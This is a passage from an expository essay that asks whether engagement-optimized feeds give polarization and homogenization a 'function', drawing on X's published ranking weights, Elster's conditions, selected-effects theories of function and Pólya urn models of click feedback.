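# Engagement Optimization and Functional Explanation: Do Polarization and Homogenization on Platforms Have Functions?

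## Feeds ranked for engagement, and what it means to explain a pattern by its effects

Social media platforms, video sites and news aggregators carry far more material than anyone could look at, so they use software called recommender systems to choose what each person sees and in what order. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of these systems in social media, news, streaming, online shopping and advertising. The large social platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour that the platform counts as success, such as clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits.

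Critics of these platforms often claim that feeds polarize people because polarization keeps people engaged. Part of this is an ordinary causal claim that ranking makes users more hostile to their political opponents. But the critics also explain polarization by engagement, which is odd because engagement is supposed to be a result of polarization. Social scientists call this a functional explanation, and most distrust it.

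The current form of the claim comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform formerly called Twitter. The researchers recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feed, which the recommender system assembles. They also filled in a questionnaire on nineteen basic values. Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the posts that the recommender system amplified tended to go against them. The researchers trace the mismatch to replies, since people often reply to posts that offend their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the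 system seems to have given them much more influence than that.

In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the study's lead author, Ziv Epstein, describes a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" and stresses that the study is observational. It compares feeds with stated values and does not measure whether anybody came to dislike the other party more.

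### One turn of the engagement loop

X is the easiest platform to describe in detail because in August 2026 it published its core ranking code and the weights it gives different signals, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several commenters there objected that outsiders cannot check whether X runs the published code. They are right, so the figures that follow may not match the system in use. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through the code.

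When someone opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. Others come from a search across the platform for posts that look promising given what this person has responded to before. For each candidate, a model then makes about sixty predictions: the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author or report the post, and also how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. Relevance and quality are not on the list. The ranking rule, which is the formula that turns the predictions into an order, adds them up with weights:

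score(user, post) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(action i | user, post)

Here P is the predicted probability of action *i*, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. X's documentation also describes the score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234.

An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. Post B irritates the same user and has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.26. Post B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. If post B also has a 0.1% chance of being reported, its score falls by 0.234 to 0.026, well below post A's. So the formula favours posts that irritate people enough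 to make them reply but not enough to make them report the post, rather than irritating posts in general.

The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, which is why JOPR rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score at all. After summing the weighted predictions, the system multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, reduces an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score, and marks down candidates that resemble one another too closely. Fifty posts remain, of which the user sees thirty-five.

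X then logs what the user does, and the log affects later rankings in two ways, which together make up the fast loop. The user's recent history is an input to the next round of predictions, so the feed can shift within minutes. Engineers also retrain the model on the accumulated records, which changes its predictions for everybody. Neither step requires anyone at the company to decide that angry posts should rank higher or lower.

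There is also a slow loop, in which staff look at the results and change the ranking rule itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that platforms adjust their weights frequently, and X has done so. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, when Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found a file in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in the 2026 code.

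A recent change to X's ranking bears directly on the claim about polarization. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study of the 715 users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that staff "were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". They therefore raised the weight of a predicted reply when the post comes from a friend. Bier called this a 15x boost, but it looks like a fourfold one in the published code, which adds a bonus of 15 to the usual 5 for original posts between people who follow each other. By his account, ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

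A loop of either speed can stabilize instead of escalating, so the existence of a loop is poor evidence that anything is heading for an extreme. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* compares recommender systems to a thermostat, using the example of a reader who gets more and more sports stories, loses interest and clicks on something else. The system then offers fewer sports stories.

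For polarization, the loop has to pass through people's minds as well as the software. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe it with three variables: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Engagement has to change what people see, what they see has to change what they think, and what they think has to change what they engage with. The recommender system determines only the first of these links, while psychology and the rest of society determine the other two.

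They found some evidence for every link. Bots that watch partisan videos tend to get more partisan videos, Fox News has had a modest effect on how its viewers vote, and people engage somewhat more with material that agrees with them. But the effects were often small, and each study measured its variables differently, so nobody could combine the results. The only work they knew of that covered all the links between users and a recommender system was a simulation. Later experiments have filled some of these gaps, but the basic difficulty remains that even strong evidence about what a feed displays doesn't establish how it affects people.

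### Two patterns that can grow together

Affective polarization and homogenization are platform-level patterns, meaning that they are features of the users or content as a whole, not of any one person or post. Affective polarization is hostility toward people on the opposing political side. It differs from disagreement on issues because two people can disagree about taxes and still like each other, and a voter with moderate opinions can loathe the other party. Homogenization is growing similarity in what different users consume or in what different creators produce.

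Polarization and homogenization can grow on a platform at the same time, even though the first suggests people pulling apart and the second people becoming alike. Suppose a platform has six users, and we rate the political slant of what each one reads from 0 to 10. At first, the three users on the left read material at 1, 3 and 5, and the three on the right read material at 5, 7 and 9. Later, everyone on the left reads material at 2 and everyone on the right reads material at 8. The differences within each group have vanished, while the average distance between the groups has grown from 4 to 6. A researcher who looked only at the average difference across all pairs of users would see it barely change, from about 3.5 to 3.6, and would miss both developments.

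People can read different things without being hostile to each other. But a platform would have both homogenization and affective polarization if people on each side read the same few things as their friends and despised those who read other things. So evidence about one pattern cannot substitute for evidence about the other. An explanation of one may not explain the other either, because whatever makes two people's feeds alike need not be what makes them angry at a third person.

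### How an effect could explain its own cause

If polarization produces engagement, the engagement comes later, so saying that polarization exists because of the engagement it generates seems to put the effect before its cause. In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) treat this as the central puzzle about functions. They also warn against avoiding the puzzle by using "function" to mean "effect" or "useful effect". "Polarization has the function of raising engagement" would then mean only that polarization raises engagement, which doesn't explain why polarization persists.

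If executives wanted engagement, believed that hostility would bring it, and built the feed accordingly, we can explain the feed by their intentions. That would be a serious accusation if true, but it raises no puzzle about citing a future result, because the executives' wants and beliefs came first and caused the rest. A functional explanation needs no such plan. It requires the engagement that polarization actually produces, and not just the engagement somebody hoped for, to help sustain polarization.

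The American sociologist Robert Merton tried to make room for explanations of this kind by distinguishing manifest functions, which are consequences that the participants intend and recognize, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognize. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. The manifest function of the ceremonies is to bring rain. If they cannot bring rain, success at doing so cannot explain why they continue, so the anthropologist turns to their latent function of reinforcing ties of kinship, which helps the group to survive.

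This explanation is incomplete. Even if the ceremonies hold the group together, we still need to know how that benefit leads people to perform them again the next year. Groups without such ceremonies may have broken up and their customs disappeared with them, or people may simply enjoy the company and come back for it. Either account would be enough if it were true, but anyone offering the explanation has to propose one and find evidence for it.

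### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist and a severe critic of functional explanation, turned this demand into a list in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote it in full. Elster considers a pattern X, an effect F and a group Z (the X is only a letter and has nothing to do with the platform). F explains X, as its function for Z, if and only if five conditions hold. With polarization as X, engagement as F and the company that runs the platform as Z, they come out as follows:

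1. Polarization produces engagement.
2. The engagement benefits the company.
3. The people who produce the polarization do not intend the engagement.
4. The company does not recognize the engagement, or at least does not recognize that polarization causes it.
5. The engagement maintains the polarization through a causal feedback loop that passes through the company.

The first condition is plausible but hard to establish. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani mention research in which strong partisans were more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side, which is the sort of evidence needed. The study of the 715 users bears instead on which posts draw replies. Angry replies to a post don't show that the members of a population dislike each other, since a calm public might also answer an outrageous post in large numbers.

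More engagement usually benefits the company by bringing in more advertising, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that in many settings better-optimized content does not translate directly into revenue. A subscription service, for instance, depends on keeping its subscribers. A functional explanation does not have to show that users or society benefit. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, observes that the consequences that make something functional can be limited to one part of a system, and Elster's reference to a particular group allows for conflict between that group and others.

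Conditions 3 and 4 fit platforms badly, because staff predict engagement for every post, log it and use it to compare versions of the product. They may not know how polarized their users are, but if Bier's account is accurate, staff at X did know that angry replies were spreading angry posts. On a strict reading, Elster's list would then rule out the functional explanation of ragebait on X from the day staff understood this, even if the replies went on maintaining the ragebait exactly as before.

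Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call it "an enormous mistake" to insist that effects be unintended and unrecognized, and would drop both conditions. They argue that almost every recurrent effect in social life is noticed by someone involved. Merton's word "latent" lumps together effects that are unintended, unrecognized, unanticipated, unofficial or merely undisclosed. In his own study of the corrupt political machines of American cities, the people involved knew what they were doing. The conditions also make functional explanations harder to test, because a benefit that must go unnoticed is very hard to disprove. In their view, this is how functional explanations got a reputation for resembling conspiracy theories.

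One argument for keeping conditions 3 and 4 is that Elster wanted to separate functional explanation from explanation by intention, and the two may merge if people can know about the effect and want it. But Jackson distinguishes three cases: people may create something for its effect, discover the effect later and keep the thing because of it, or never notice the effect. Elster accepts only the third case, though only the first is plainly a matter of design. In the second, a company might find an engaging feature by accident and keep it after seeing the figures. The feature then persists because of its effect, even though the company had no plan when the feature appeared. This differs enough from design that we can drop conditions 3 and 4.

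What staff know about a pattern's effects is part of the causal story, though explaining the pattern by those effects doesn't require that they know. Their knowledge can complete the feedback loop, when a company keeps what is profitable, or it can break the loop. By Bier's account, staff broke it when they saw that replies were feeding ragebait and changed the rule so that replies would feed it less.

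The fifth condition, feedback, matters most because it rules out effects that are beneficial only by luck. A cold winter raises a gas company's sales and is good for the company, but the sales don't explain the cold. Similarly, parties, broadcasters and old grievances may have made people hostile, and platforms may then have profited from the hostility without doing anything to maintain it. In that case conditions 1 and 2 would be true, but the functional explanation would be false. People who defend the explanation by pointing to the profits therefore haven't shown that the feedback condition is met.

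The feedback condition also removes the puzzle about time, because each cause comes before its effect. This week's engagement affects what the system displays next week, and that display may help keep people hostile the week after. The condition concerns what maintains the hostility, so it can hold even if the hostility began elsewhere. Philosophers usually explain how an effect can help maintain its own cause by appealing to a history of selection, in which things with the effect last longer or are copied more than things without it.

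### Can a well-supported law replace the mechanism?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), held that its central claims are functional explanations and that they can be sound before anyone knows how the feedback works. He took them to be explanations by tendency, which have the form "e occurred because it would cause f", as quoted on Greg's Philosophy Blog. They explain an event by a fact about the situation beforehand, namely that an event of this type would have a certain effect if it happened. Here too, the explanation doesn't require a later effect to cause an earlier event.

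Cohen thought that laws could support explanations of this type. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of Elster's chapter, gives their form as "If (if A, then B), then A". Applied to platforms, such a law would say that polarization comes about wherever it would raise engagement. Suppose researchers compared a hundred platforms and found that polarization rose on those where it would raise engagement and on no others. Cohen would say that they had good grounds for believing that it rose because it would raise engagement, even if they could not yet say how. He compares this to biology before Darwin, when naturalists could see that animals tended to have the organs that were useful to them. They could reasonably conclude that this usefulness helped explain why animals had those organs, even though they did not yet know that the mechanism was natural selection.

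This argument is reasonable. People knew that willow bark eased pain long before they knew how, and it would be odd to hold sociologists to a stricter standard than pharmacists.

Elster answers that a third factor may produce both polarization and its tendency to raise engagement. A bitter election campaign, for example, makes people hostile to the other side. It also makes hostility more engaging, since there are more political posts to argue over and more people to argue with. Across many countries and years, polarization would then appear where it would raise engagement, consistent with the law, even though engagement did nothing to cause it. More observations of the same kind would not help, because the elections would account for all of them. In seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright describes Elster's worry as how to tell a robust functional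 explanation from a phony one. Wright's notes say that sloppy functionalism is too easy and that Elster saw no safeguard except to specify the feedback.

*Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* (2005) argues that functional claims face a difficulty beyond the ordinary problems with correlations, which researchers routinely handle without knowing mechanisms. Functional claims involve second-order causal claims, in which one causal relation is itself the cause of something. "Polarization raises engagement" is a first-order claim, which one could test by changing how polarized people are and measuring their engagement. The functional claim is that polarization persists *because* it raises engagement. Testing that directly would require changing whether polarization raises engagement, holding everything else constant, and seeing whether polarization persists. Historians can hardly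 ever do this. A researcher who knows the mechanism can get around the problem by checking each link in the causal chain separately. The paper adds that the mechanism need not consist of interactions between individual people, so this approach can still apply when much of the mechanism is a model retraining on logged data.

Platforms can come closer to the direct test than most institutions because, although they cannot easily stop hostile people from replying to each other, they decide how replies affect the ranking. Suppose a company set the weight of predicted replies to zero for a random half of a country's towns. Hostile posts would still draw replies there, but the replies would no longer push similar posts up through that term of the formula. If hostility then faded in those towns and held steady elsewhere, that would be good evidence for the feedback condition. If it continued in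 those towns, that would suggest something else was maintaining it. X's change to the reply weight was a rough version of this trial, but no one outside the company has seen a comparison group. If ragebait did fall as far as Bier says, the reply weight had been keeping it in people's feeds, though the change is not evidence about how users feel toward each other.

Cohen allows us to explain first and find the mechanism later, but this is therefore of little use to critics of platforms. They have no law of the kind he had in mind, only a handful of platforms that copy one another and operate amid the same elections. But they can see unusually well how platforms work, and a feedback loop can run through a company in more than one way. A model retrains on clicks that nobody reviews. Staff test two versions of a product and keep the one with the better figures. Creators watch their own numbers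 and post more of whatever did well. Such selection preserves a model setting, a version of an app or a style of post. Critics need a further argument to show that it also preserves a polarized public.

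## When a history of selection gives something a function

Feedback can keep a thing in place without giving it a function. The American philosopher Larry Wright ran into this problem with a definition he published in 1973, which is still where most philosophers who write about functions begin. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, gives it in Wright's later wording, which comes to this. The function of X is Z if

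(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z results from X's being there.

Under Wright's definition, pumping blood is the function of hearts, since hearts are there because they pump blood and the pumping results from their being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise does not explain why animals have them. Noses hold up glasses, which is useful, but that is not why people have noses. The definition therefore separates functions from accidental benefits, and Godfrey-Smith counts this as one of its two main advances.

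Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, answered Wright in 1976 with the example of a leaking hose. A scientist is running a machine that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose when the hose splits. He goes to mend it, and the escaping gas knocks him out. The split is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the split is there, so by Wright's definition, letting out gas is the function of the split. Mark Bedau gives an example without a person. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash keeps the stick in place, and continues only because the stick stays there.

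The split and the stick both persist through their own effects, much as Elster's feedback condition requires, yet neither seems to have a function. If the stick slipped free, nobody would say that it had failed at its job. A feud between neighbours can work the same way, with each insult provoking the next, and it would be odd to conclude that the insults are *for* prolonging the feud. So a critic who showed that hostility on a platform feeds itself would have explained why it lasts, but on most philosophers' accounts would not yet have shown that it has a function. (Some do accept certain self-maintaining loops as enough.)

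### Rivals and copies

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander kept Wright's idea that a function explains why something is there, but required the explanation to appeal to past selection. On their selected effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it over alternatives. Philosophers call this its selected effect or proper function, to distinguish it from looser senses of the word, such as whatever a part contributes to a larger system.

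*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) uses the zebra's stripes as its standard example. Biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, though biologists don't fully understand why. Suppose a herd has fifty striped zebras and fifty plain ones, and that because of the flies, the striped ones leave an average of 1.1 offspring each and the plain ones 0.9. The next generation has 55 striped zebras and 45 plain ones. After ten generations at the same rates, about 88% of the herd is striped. Today's zebras then have stripes partly because stripes kept flies off earlier zebras. Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but this is not a function because it played no part in that history.

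*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) explains that Millikan's version requires both copying and selection. B is a copy of A if B resembles A because of A, so that a different A would have led to a correspondingly different B. A photocopy of a page is a copy in this sense, but a child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because a parent who loses an arm in childhood still has two-armed children. Arms and hearts qualify indirectly, because the genes that build them are copies of earlier genes.

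Copying alone does not give something a function. The Earth's orbit meets Millikan's definition of copying, because the Earth's position and velocity this year bring about the same position and velocity next year, and a different orbit this year would have led to a different one next year. But the orbit has no function. Millikan therefore also requires that items with some characteristic produced the effect more often than items without it, because of that characteristic, and that this difference helps explain why such items exist now. Striped zebras deterred more flies than plain ones did, because of their stripes, and this helps explain why zebras have stripes now. The Earth's orbit was not selected over other orbits, and Boorse's split neither descended from earlier splits nor was selected over splits that leaked less gas.

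A history of selection also explains how a trait can malfunction. The trait is supposed to do what it was selected for, even if its present condition prevents it from doing so. A malformed heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood even if it has never pumped any. "Supposed to" does not imply approval here. Garson stresses that functions in this sense have nothing to do with values or ethics, so if a feature of a feed had the function of making people angry, that would not count in its favour.

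A trait's function does not have to explain why the trait is common. Garson (2024) gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird whose males come in three forms. Selection can hold such forms at stable proportions. The rarest form, which mimics females, makes up only about 1% of males, but its unusual features still have functions. The relevant selection also has to be fairly recent. Godfrey-Smith ties a trait's function to what has recently maintained it, which may differ from what first established it.

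### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

Traits occur together, so a process that favours one trait carries others along with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with one of his son's toys, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above it. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and when the child shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it reaches holes too small for it. The smallest balls end up at the bottom.

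The balls also differ in colour. Suppose all the smallest ones are green. Shaking the toy then selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, not for being green. A small red ball would also fall to the bottom, and a large green one would stay near the top. Sober calls this the difference between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. Someone who looked only at the bottom layer could not tell which property had mattered. *From Toys to Games* points out that biologists face the same difficulty, because traits are often linked and evolve together even if only one of them helps the organism.

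Suppose a company keeps a new version of its feed because people spend longer on it, and this version also leaves them angrier. If they stay longer because they are angry, the company has selected the version for its tendency to anger people. But if they stay because videos now load faster, and the anger comes from another change in the same update, then the anger is a by-product. Viewing time could be identical in the two cases.

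### Lasting without leaving copies

Many things outlast their rivals without reproducing, and Garson argues that they can have functions too. He begins with trial and error, where a caged animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and pulls the lever more often once doing so brings food. Millikan treats each pull as a copy of an earlier pull. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition has lasted while others faded, which involves no copying.

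His main example is the synapse, the connection through which one nerve cell acts on another. In experiments from the 1960s, neuroscientists covered one eye of newborn kittens. Most cells in the relevant part of a normal cat's brain respond to both eyes, but in these kittens most came to respond only to the open eye, even after the other was uncovered. Disuse alone doesn't explain the change, because when researchers deprived kittens of sight in both eyes, the cells kept their responses to both. The active synapses from the open eye must therefore have displaced the inactive ones. The surviving synapses are there because they carry visual information, even though synapses don't reproduce.

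Garson defends this extension by arguing that people accepted the selected effects theory because it distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why things are there and allows for malfunction. Appealing to a history of outlasting rivals also does all three, so it seems arbitrary to require copying. On his generalized selected effects theory, something's function is the activity that led it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals within a population.

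This still requires selection, not just strengthening. When one nerve cell repeatedly activates another, the link between them often grows stronger, a regularity known as Hebb's rule. Garson says this strengthening creates no new function if no other link loses out.

The wider theory implies that functions can conflict. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while a person's own learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against the theory. Garson replies that the older theory has them too, since selection can favour a trait among individuals and oppose it among groups. This reply seems right, and such conflicts could matter on platforms, where selection in one loop may favour what selection in another opposes.

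### The trouble with rocks

If a hundred sticks are put in Bedau's stream, those that create enough backwash will stay by the rocks while the rest float away. Does backwash have a function just because there are more sticks? Philosophers usually discuss this problem using rocks on a beach. Waves wear away the soft rocks first, so the hard ones last longer. If lasting longer is enough to give a trait a function, then hardness has the function of resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

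Garson rejects this because he wants a theory of what biologists are talking about when they ascribe functions, and they ascribe them to hearts and wings but not to rocks or hurricanes. His first solution was to require that selection take place in a population, whose members must affect one another's chances. Scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others.

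Neander then asked Garson about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves come in. Garson answered that members of a population must interact with many others, not just their neighbours. One can measure this by dividing the number of pairs that interact by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks in a row, each touching only the next, have 9 interacting pairs out of 45, or 0.2. But Roloff observes that a pile of three rocks, all touching, scores 1, the maximum. Brandon Conley proposed putting rocks in a container and shaking it hard. Peter Schulte imagined them smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, suggested pebbles small enough for each wave to lift and mix. In these cases, the rocks can affect many others, and the hard ones still outlast the soft ones.

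Schulte concluded that members of a population have to compete, which he defined as improving one's own chances in a way that harms another's. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one isn't competing by this definition, because it gains nothing and even wears down a little itself. Garson accepts most of this but thinks the definition is too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it helps itself and harms the other drinkers, but it isn't competing with them, because competition requires something to compete over.

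Garson's 2024 definition of a population therefore requires a shared resource. The members must be individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of the resource changes how well the others can use it. The effect can be harmful or helpful. Animals help one another use a pool, for example, when together they scare another species away from it. The definition handles the rock examples that refuted his earlier ones, because rocks that collide use no common resource and so have no functions. It is less clear that it excludes the sticks, because if a rock in the stream has room for only one stick, each stick that settles there keeps the others out, and Garson would have to explain why the place is not a resource.

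Bourrat would drop the population requirement and accept that rocks have functions, though weak and uninteresting ones. He proposes measuring how much adaptation a selection process produces and treating functions as a matter of degree, so that a rock's hardness would have far less of a function than a heart. He also cites a case from the biologist Richard Lewontin in which two strains of bacteria grow in a tube with more food than they need. If one strain divides faster, natural selection is taking place, even though neither strain affects the other.

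This objection is serious because a new mutation that made one strain faster would have no function under Garson's definition until food ran short, which seems odd. Garson replies that the alternative is to define a population by drawing a boundary in space and time. Researchers could then draw it around the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America, and what has a function would depend on their choice. His definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether animals affect each other's access to food, which nobody chooses.

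The dispute matters more for whole publics than for posts in a feed. Posts plainly share a scarce resource, because a post that takes a place in the feed keeps another out. But one country's public can become more polarized than another's without taking anything from it.

### What copying adds

Roloff thinks that even if the generalized theory can define its populations, the functions it adds are marginal. Copying can increase the number of things with a trait, whereas lasting longer can only increase their share of what remains. Suppose a beach has fifty hard rocks and fifty soft ones, and half the soft ones wear away. The share of hard rocks rises from 50% to 67%, but there are still only fifty of them. In the herd of zebras, the number of striped animals grew. When copies vary in new ways, selection can also build on earlier successes, which is how it produces something as complicated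 as an eye.

Roloff's other argument uses Sober's distinction. Breeding can separate a useful trait from an animal's other traits, because offspring inherit some traits and not others. A synapse or a rock that lasts keeps nearly all its properties. On Roloff's view, its survival therefore explains why this individual is still here, but not why it has one trait rather than another. This is a real difference between the two kinds of history, but it does not show that lasting longer can never yield a function. The kittens' synapses survived because of what they did, even if their other properties survived with them. Roloff allows that such explanations may have some value.

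Roloff and Conley prefer to explain the functions of new brain structures using Millikan's distinction between *direct* and *derived* proper functions. A thing gets a direct proper function from its own history of copying and selection, and a derived one from whatever produced it. Evolution favoured brains that strengthen the connections behind successful behaviour. If such a brain strengthens a connection that makes an octopus retreat from a crab that hurts it, the connection has the derived function of causing retreat, even if no synapse leaves copies. It has this function because the brain performs its own function by producing such connections.

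Garson accepts the distinction but finds this a needlessly roundabout way to give synapses functions. He also denies that a copying requirement rules out absurd cases. Bedau described clay crystals that meet the conditions for natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. The crystals and bearings leave copies, but nobody would call a rough bearing defective for that reason.

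A product inherits a derived function from its producer only if making that product is part of how the producer does its job. A heart's noise does not inherit the function of circulating blood, because making noise is not part of how the heart pumps. So even if a company's ranking system has the function of raising engagement, critics of platforms cannot assume that everything the system produces inherits that function. A polarized public would inherit it only if the system raised engagement by polarizing people, rather than polarizing them as a side effect.

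### Institutions that keep themselves going

In *The functions of institutions*, the philosophers Hindriks and Guala (2019) apply these ideas to social life. They hold that the function of institutions is to promote cooperation, because the benefits of cooperation explain why institutions persist. Money is one of their examples. Ann has meat and wants Bob's vegetables, but Bob does not want meat. Under barter, Ann has to find someone who wants her meat and has something Bob will accept. With money, she can sell the meat to anyone who wants it and then pay Bob.

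Hindriks and Guala argue that institutions are equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. For example, if other drivers stop at red lights and go at green ones, each driver does best to do the same. They also argue that the benefits of institutions make them stable. They use Wright's definition of function and add that their claims also hold on Millikan's.

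That last step needs more than an equilibrium. A rule that everyone follows because everyone else does can last without ever having outcompeted another rule. It may be useful, but its history could be more like that of Bedau's stick than the zebra's stripes. Hindriks and Guala say that the benefits arguably play a crucial role in a process that only some institutions survive. If so, institutions could have selected effects, and Garson calls this plausible for some of them. Beyond showing that money is useful and widespread, the evidence would have to show that traders with both options gave up barter because money made exchange easier, or that communities using money displaced or converted those that did not.

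### Four questions to ask of any loop

These cases suggest four questions to ask when somebody claims that a loop on a platform selects something for its effects:

1. **What varies?** Boorse's hose had one split and Bedau's stream had one stick, so neither had rivals to outlast.
2. **Do the variants compete?** Scattered rocks vary in hardness, and some last longer than others, but none of them loses out because another survives. In the kittens, some synapses disappeared because others stayed. Where there is no competition, Garson finds no function, while Bourrat would still allow a weak one.
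3. **Which effect decides what is kept?** In Sober's toy, the green balls reached the bottom because they were small. An effect that merely accompanies the decisive one is a by-product, however regularly it turns up.
4. **Is the pattern itself a variant?** Selection can keep female mimics at about 1% of male ruffs, but the competition that explains this is between birds. It is not between populations with 1% of mimics and populations with 5%. The mimic's features therefore have functions, and the figure of 1% does not. A polarized public is also a feature of a whole population. To have a function of its own, it would have to win out over less polarized publics because of the engagement it produced.

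## Retraining on clicks, and how it makes consumption more alike

In the fast loop, the system is retrained on clicks, and people can click only on what it shows them. An item that it shows widely therefore collects more clicks than an equally good one that it seldom shows. The next model then learns partly what people like and partly what the last model showed them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

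Position alone can strongly affect how many clicks a post gets. The simulation uses a formula to approximate how clicks fall off down a ranked list. The formula gives the second item 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth item 16%. If clicks followed those weights, two equally good posts in the top two places would split their clicks about 64 to 36. A model trained on those clicks without correcting for position would rate the first post well above the second and keep it on top.

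### Two equally good items in an urn

The simplest model of this process is Pólya's urn, which starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If black balls are clicks on item A and red balls are clicks on item B, each item starts with one click, and its chance of getting the next click equals its share of the clicks so far.

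The first new click is equally likely to go to either item. If A gets it, A has two of the three clicks, so its chance of getting the next one is 2/3. The chance that A gets both new clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The same is true of B, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. So after two new clicks, totals of 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 are equally likely. After a hundred new clicks, A is equally likely to have gained any number of them from 0 to 100. If a fair coin had decided each click instead, A would have gained between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

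Each item's share of the clicks eventually settles. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (van der Hofstad, Holmes and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard result that the final share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Half the time, then, one item ends up with more than three times as many clicks as the other, although the two are equally good.

A's share has no tendency to return to one half. If A has 70% of the clicks, it has a 70% chance of getting the next one, so on average its share stays the same. Later clicks also change the share less. The first moves A's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is why, as *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) observes, the first handful of draws largely determines the result.

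Luck matters less when the items start with more clicks. A theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* covers urns with any starting numbers. If each item begins with ten clicks instead of one, the chance that one ends up with more than three times as many clicks as the other drops from 50% to about 2%.

The result also depends on how strongly past clicks attract new ones. Suppose an item's chance of getting the next click is proportional to the square of its clicks so far. At 2–1, A's chance is then 4/5 instead of 2/3, and from some point on, every click goes to the same item. To see why, suppose each item collects clicks separately, at a rate equal to the square of the clicks it already has. The average waits between clicks are then 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so an item would collect infinitely many clicks in a finite time. When the first item does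 this, the other has only finitely many clicks and never gets another. In the ordinary urn, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so both items keep getting clicks.

Weaker reinforcement has the opposite effect. Van der Hofstad and colleagues note that if the chances depend on the square roots of past clicks, the two items end up with equal shares. The shares also become equal in Friedman's urn, where each draw adds some balls of the other colour too. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* contrasts this urn with Pólya's. A platform that showed items at random some of the time would similarly even out the shares of two equally good items. So the loop can produce a single winner, a lasting but accidental lead or no lead at all.

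### When seeing something changes how much a person wants it

In the urn model, clicks change what people see but not what they like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if exposure changes tastes as well. Its model represents one user's interest in each item as a number, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. If an item is self-reinforcing, her interest rises by a small step when she clicks on it and falls by the same step when she sees it and doesn't click. At an interest of 0, she clicks half the time, so her interest is as likely to rise as to fall. At an interest of 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest tends to rise, and she clicks even more. Below 0, her interest tends to fall.

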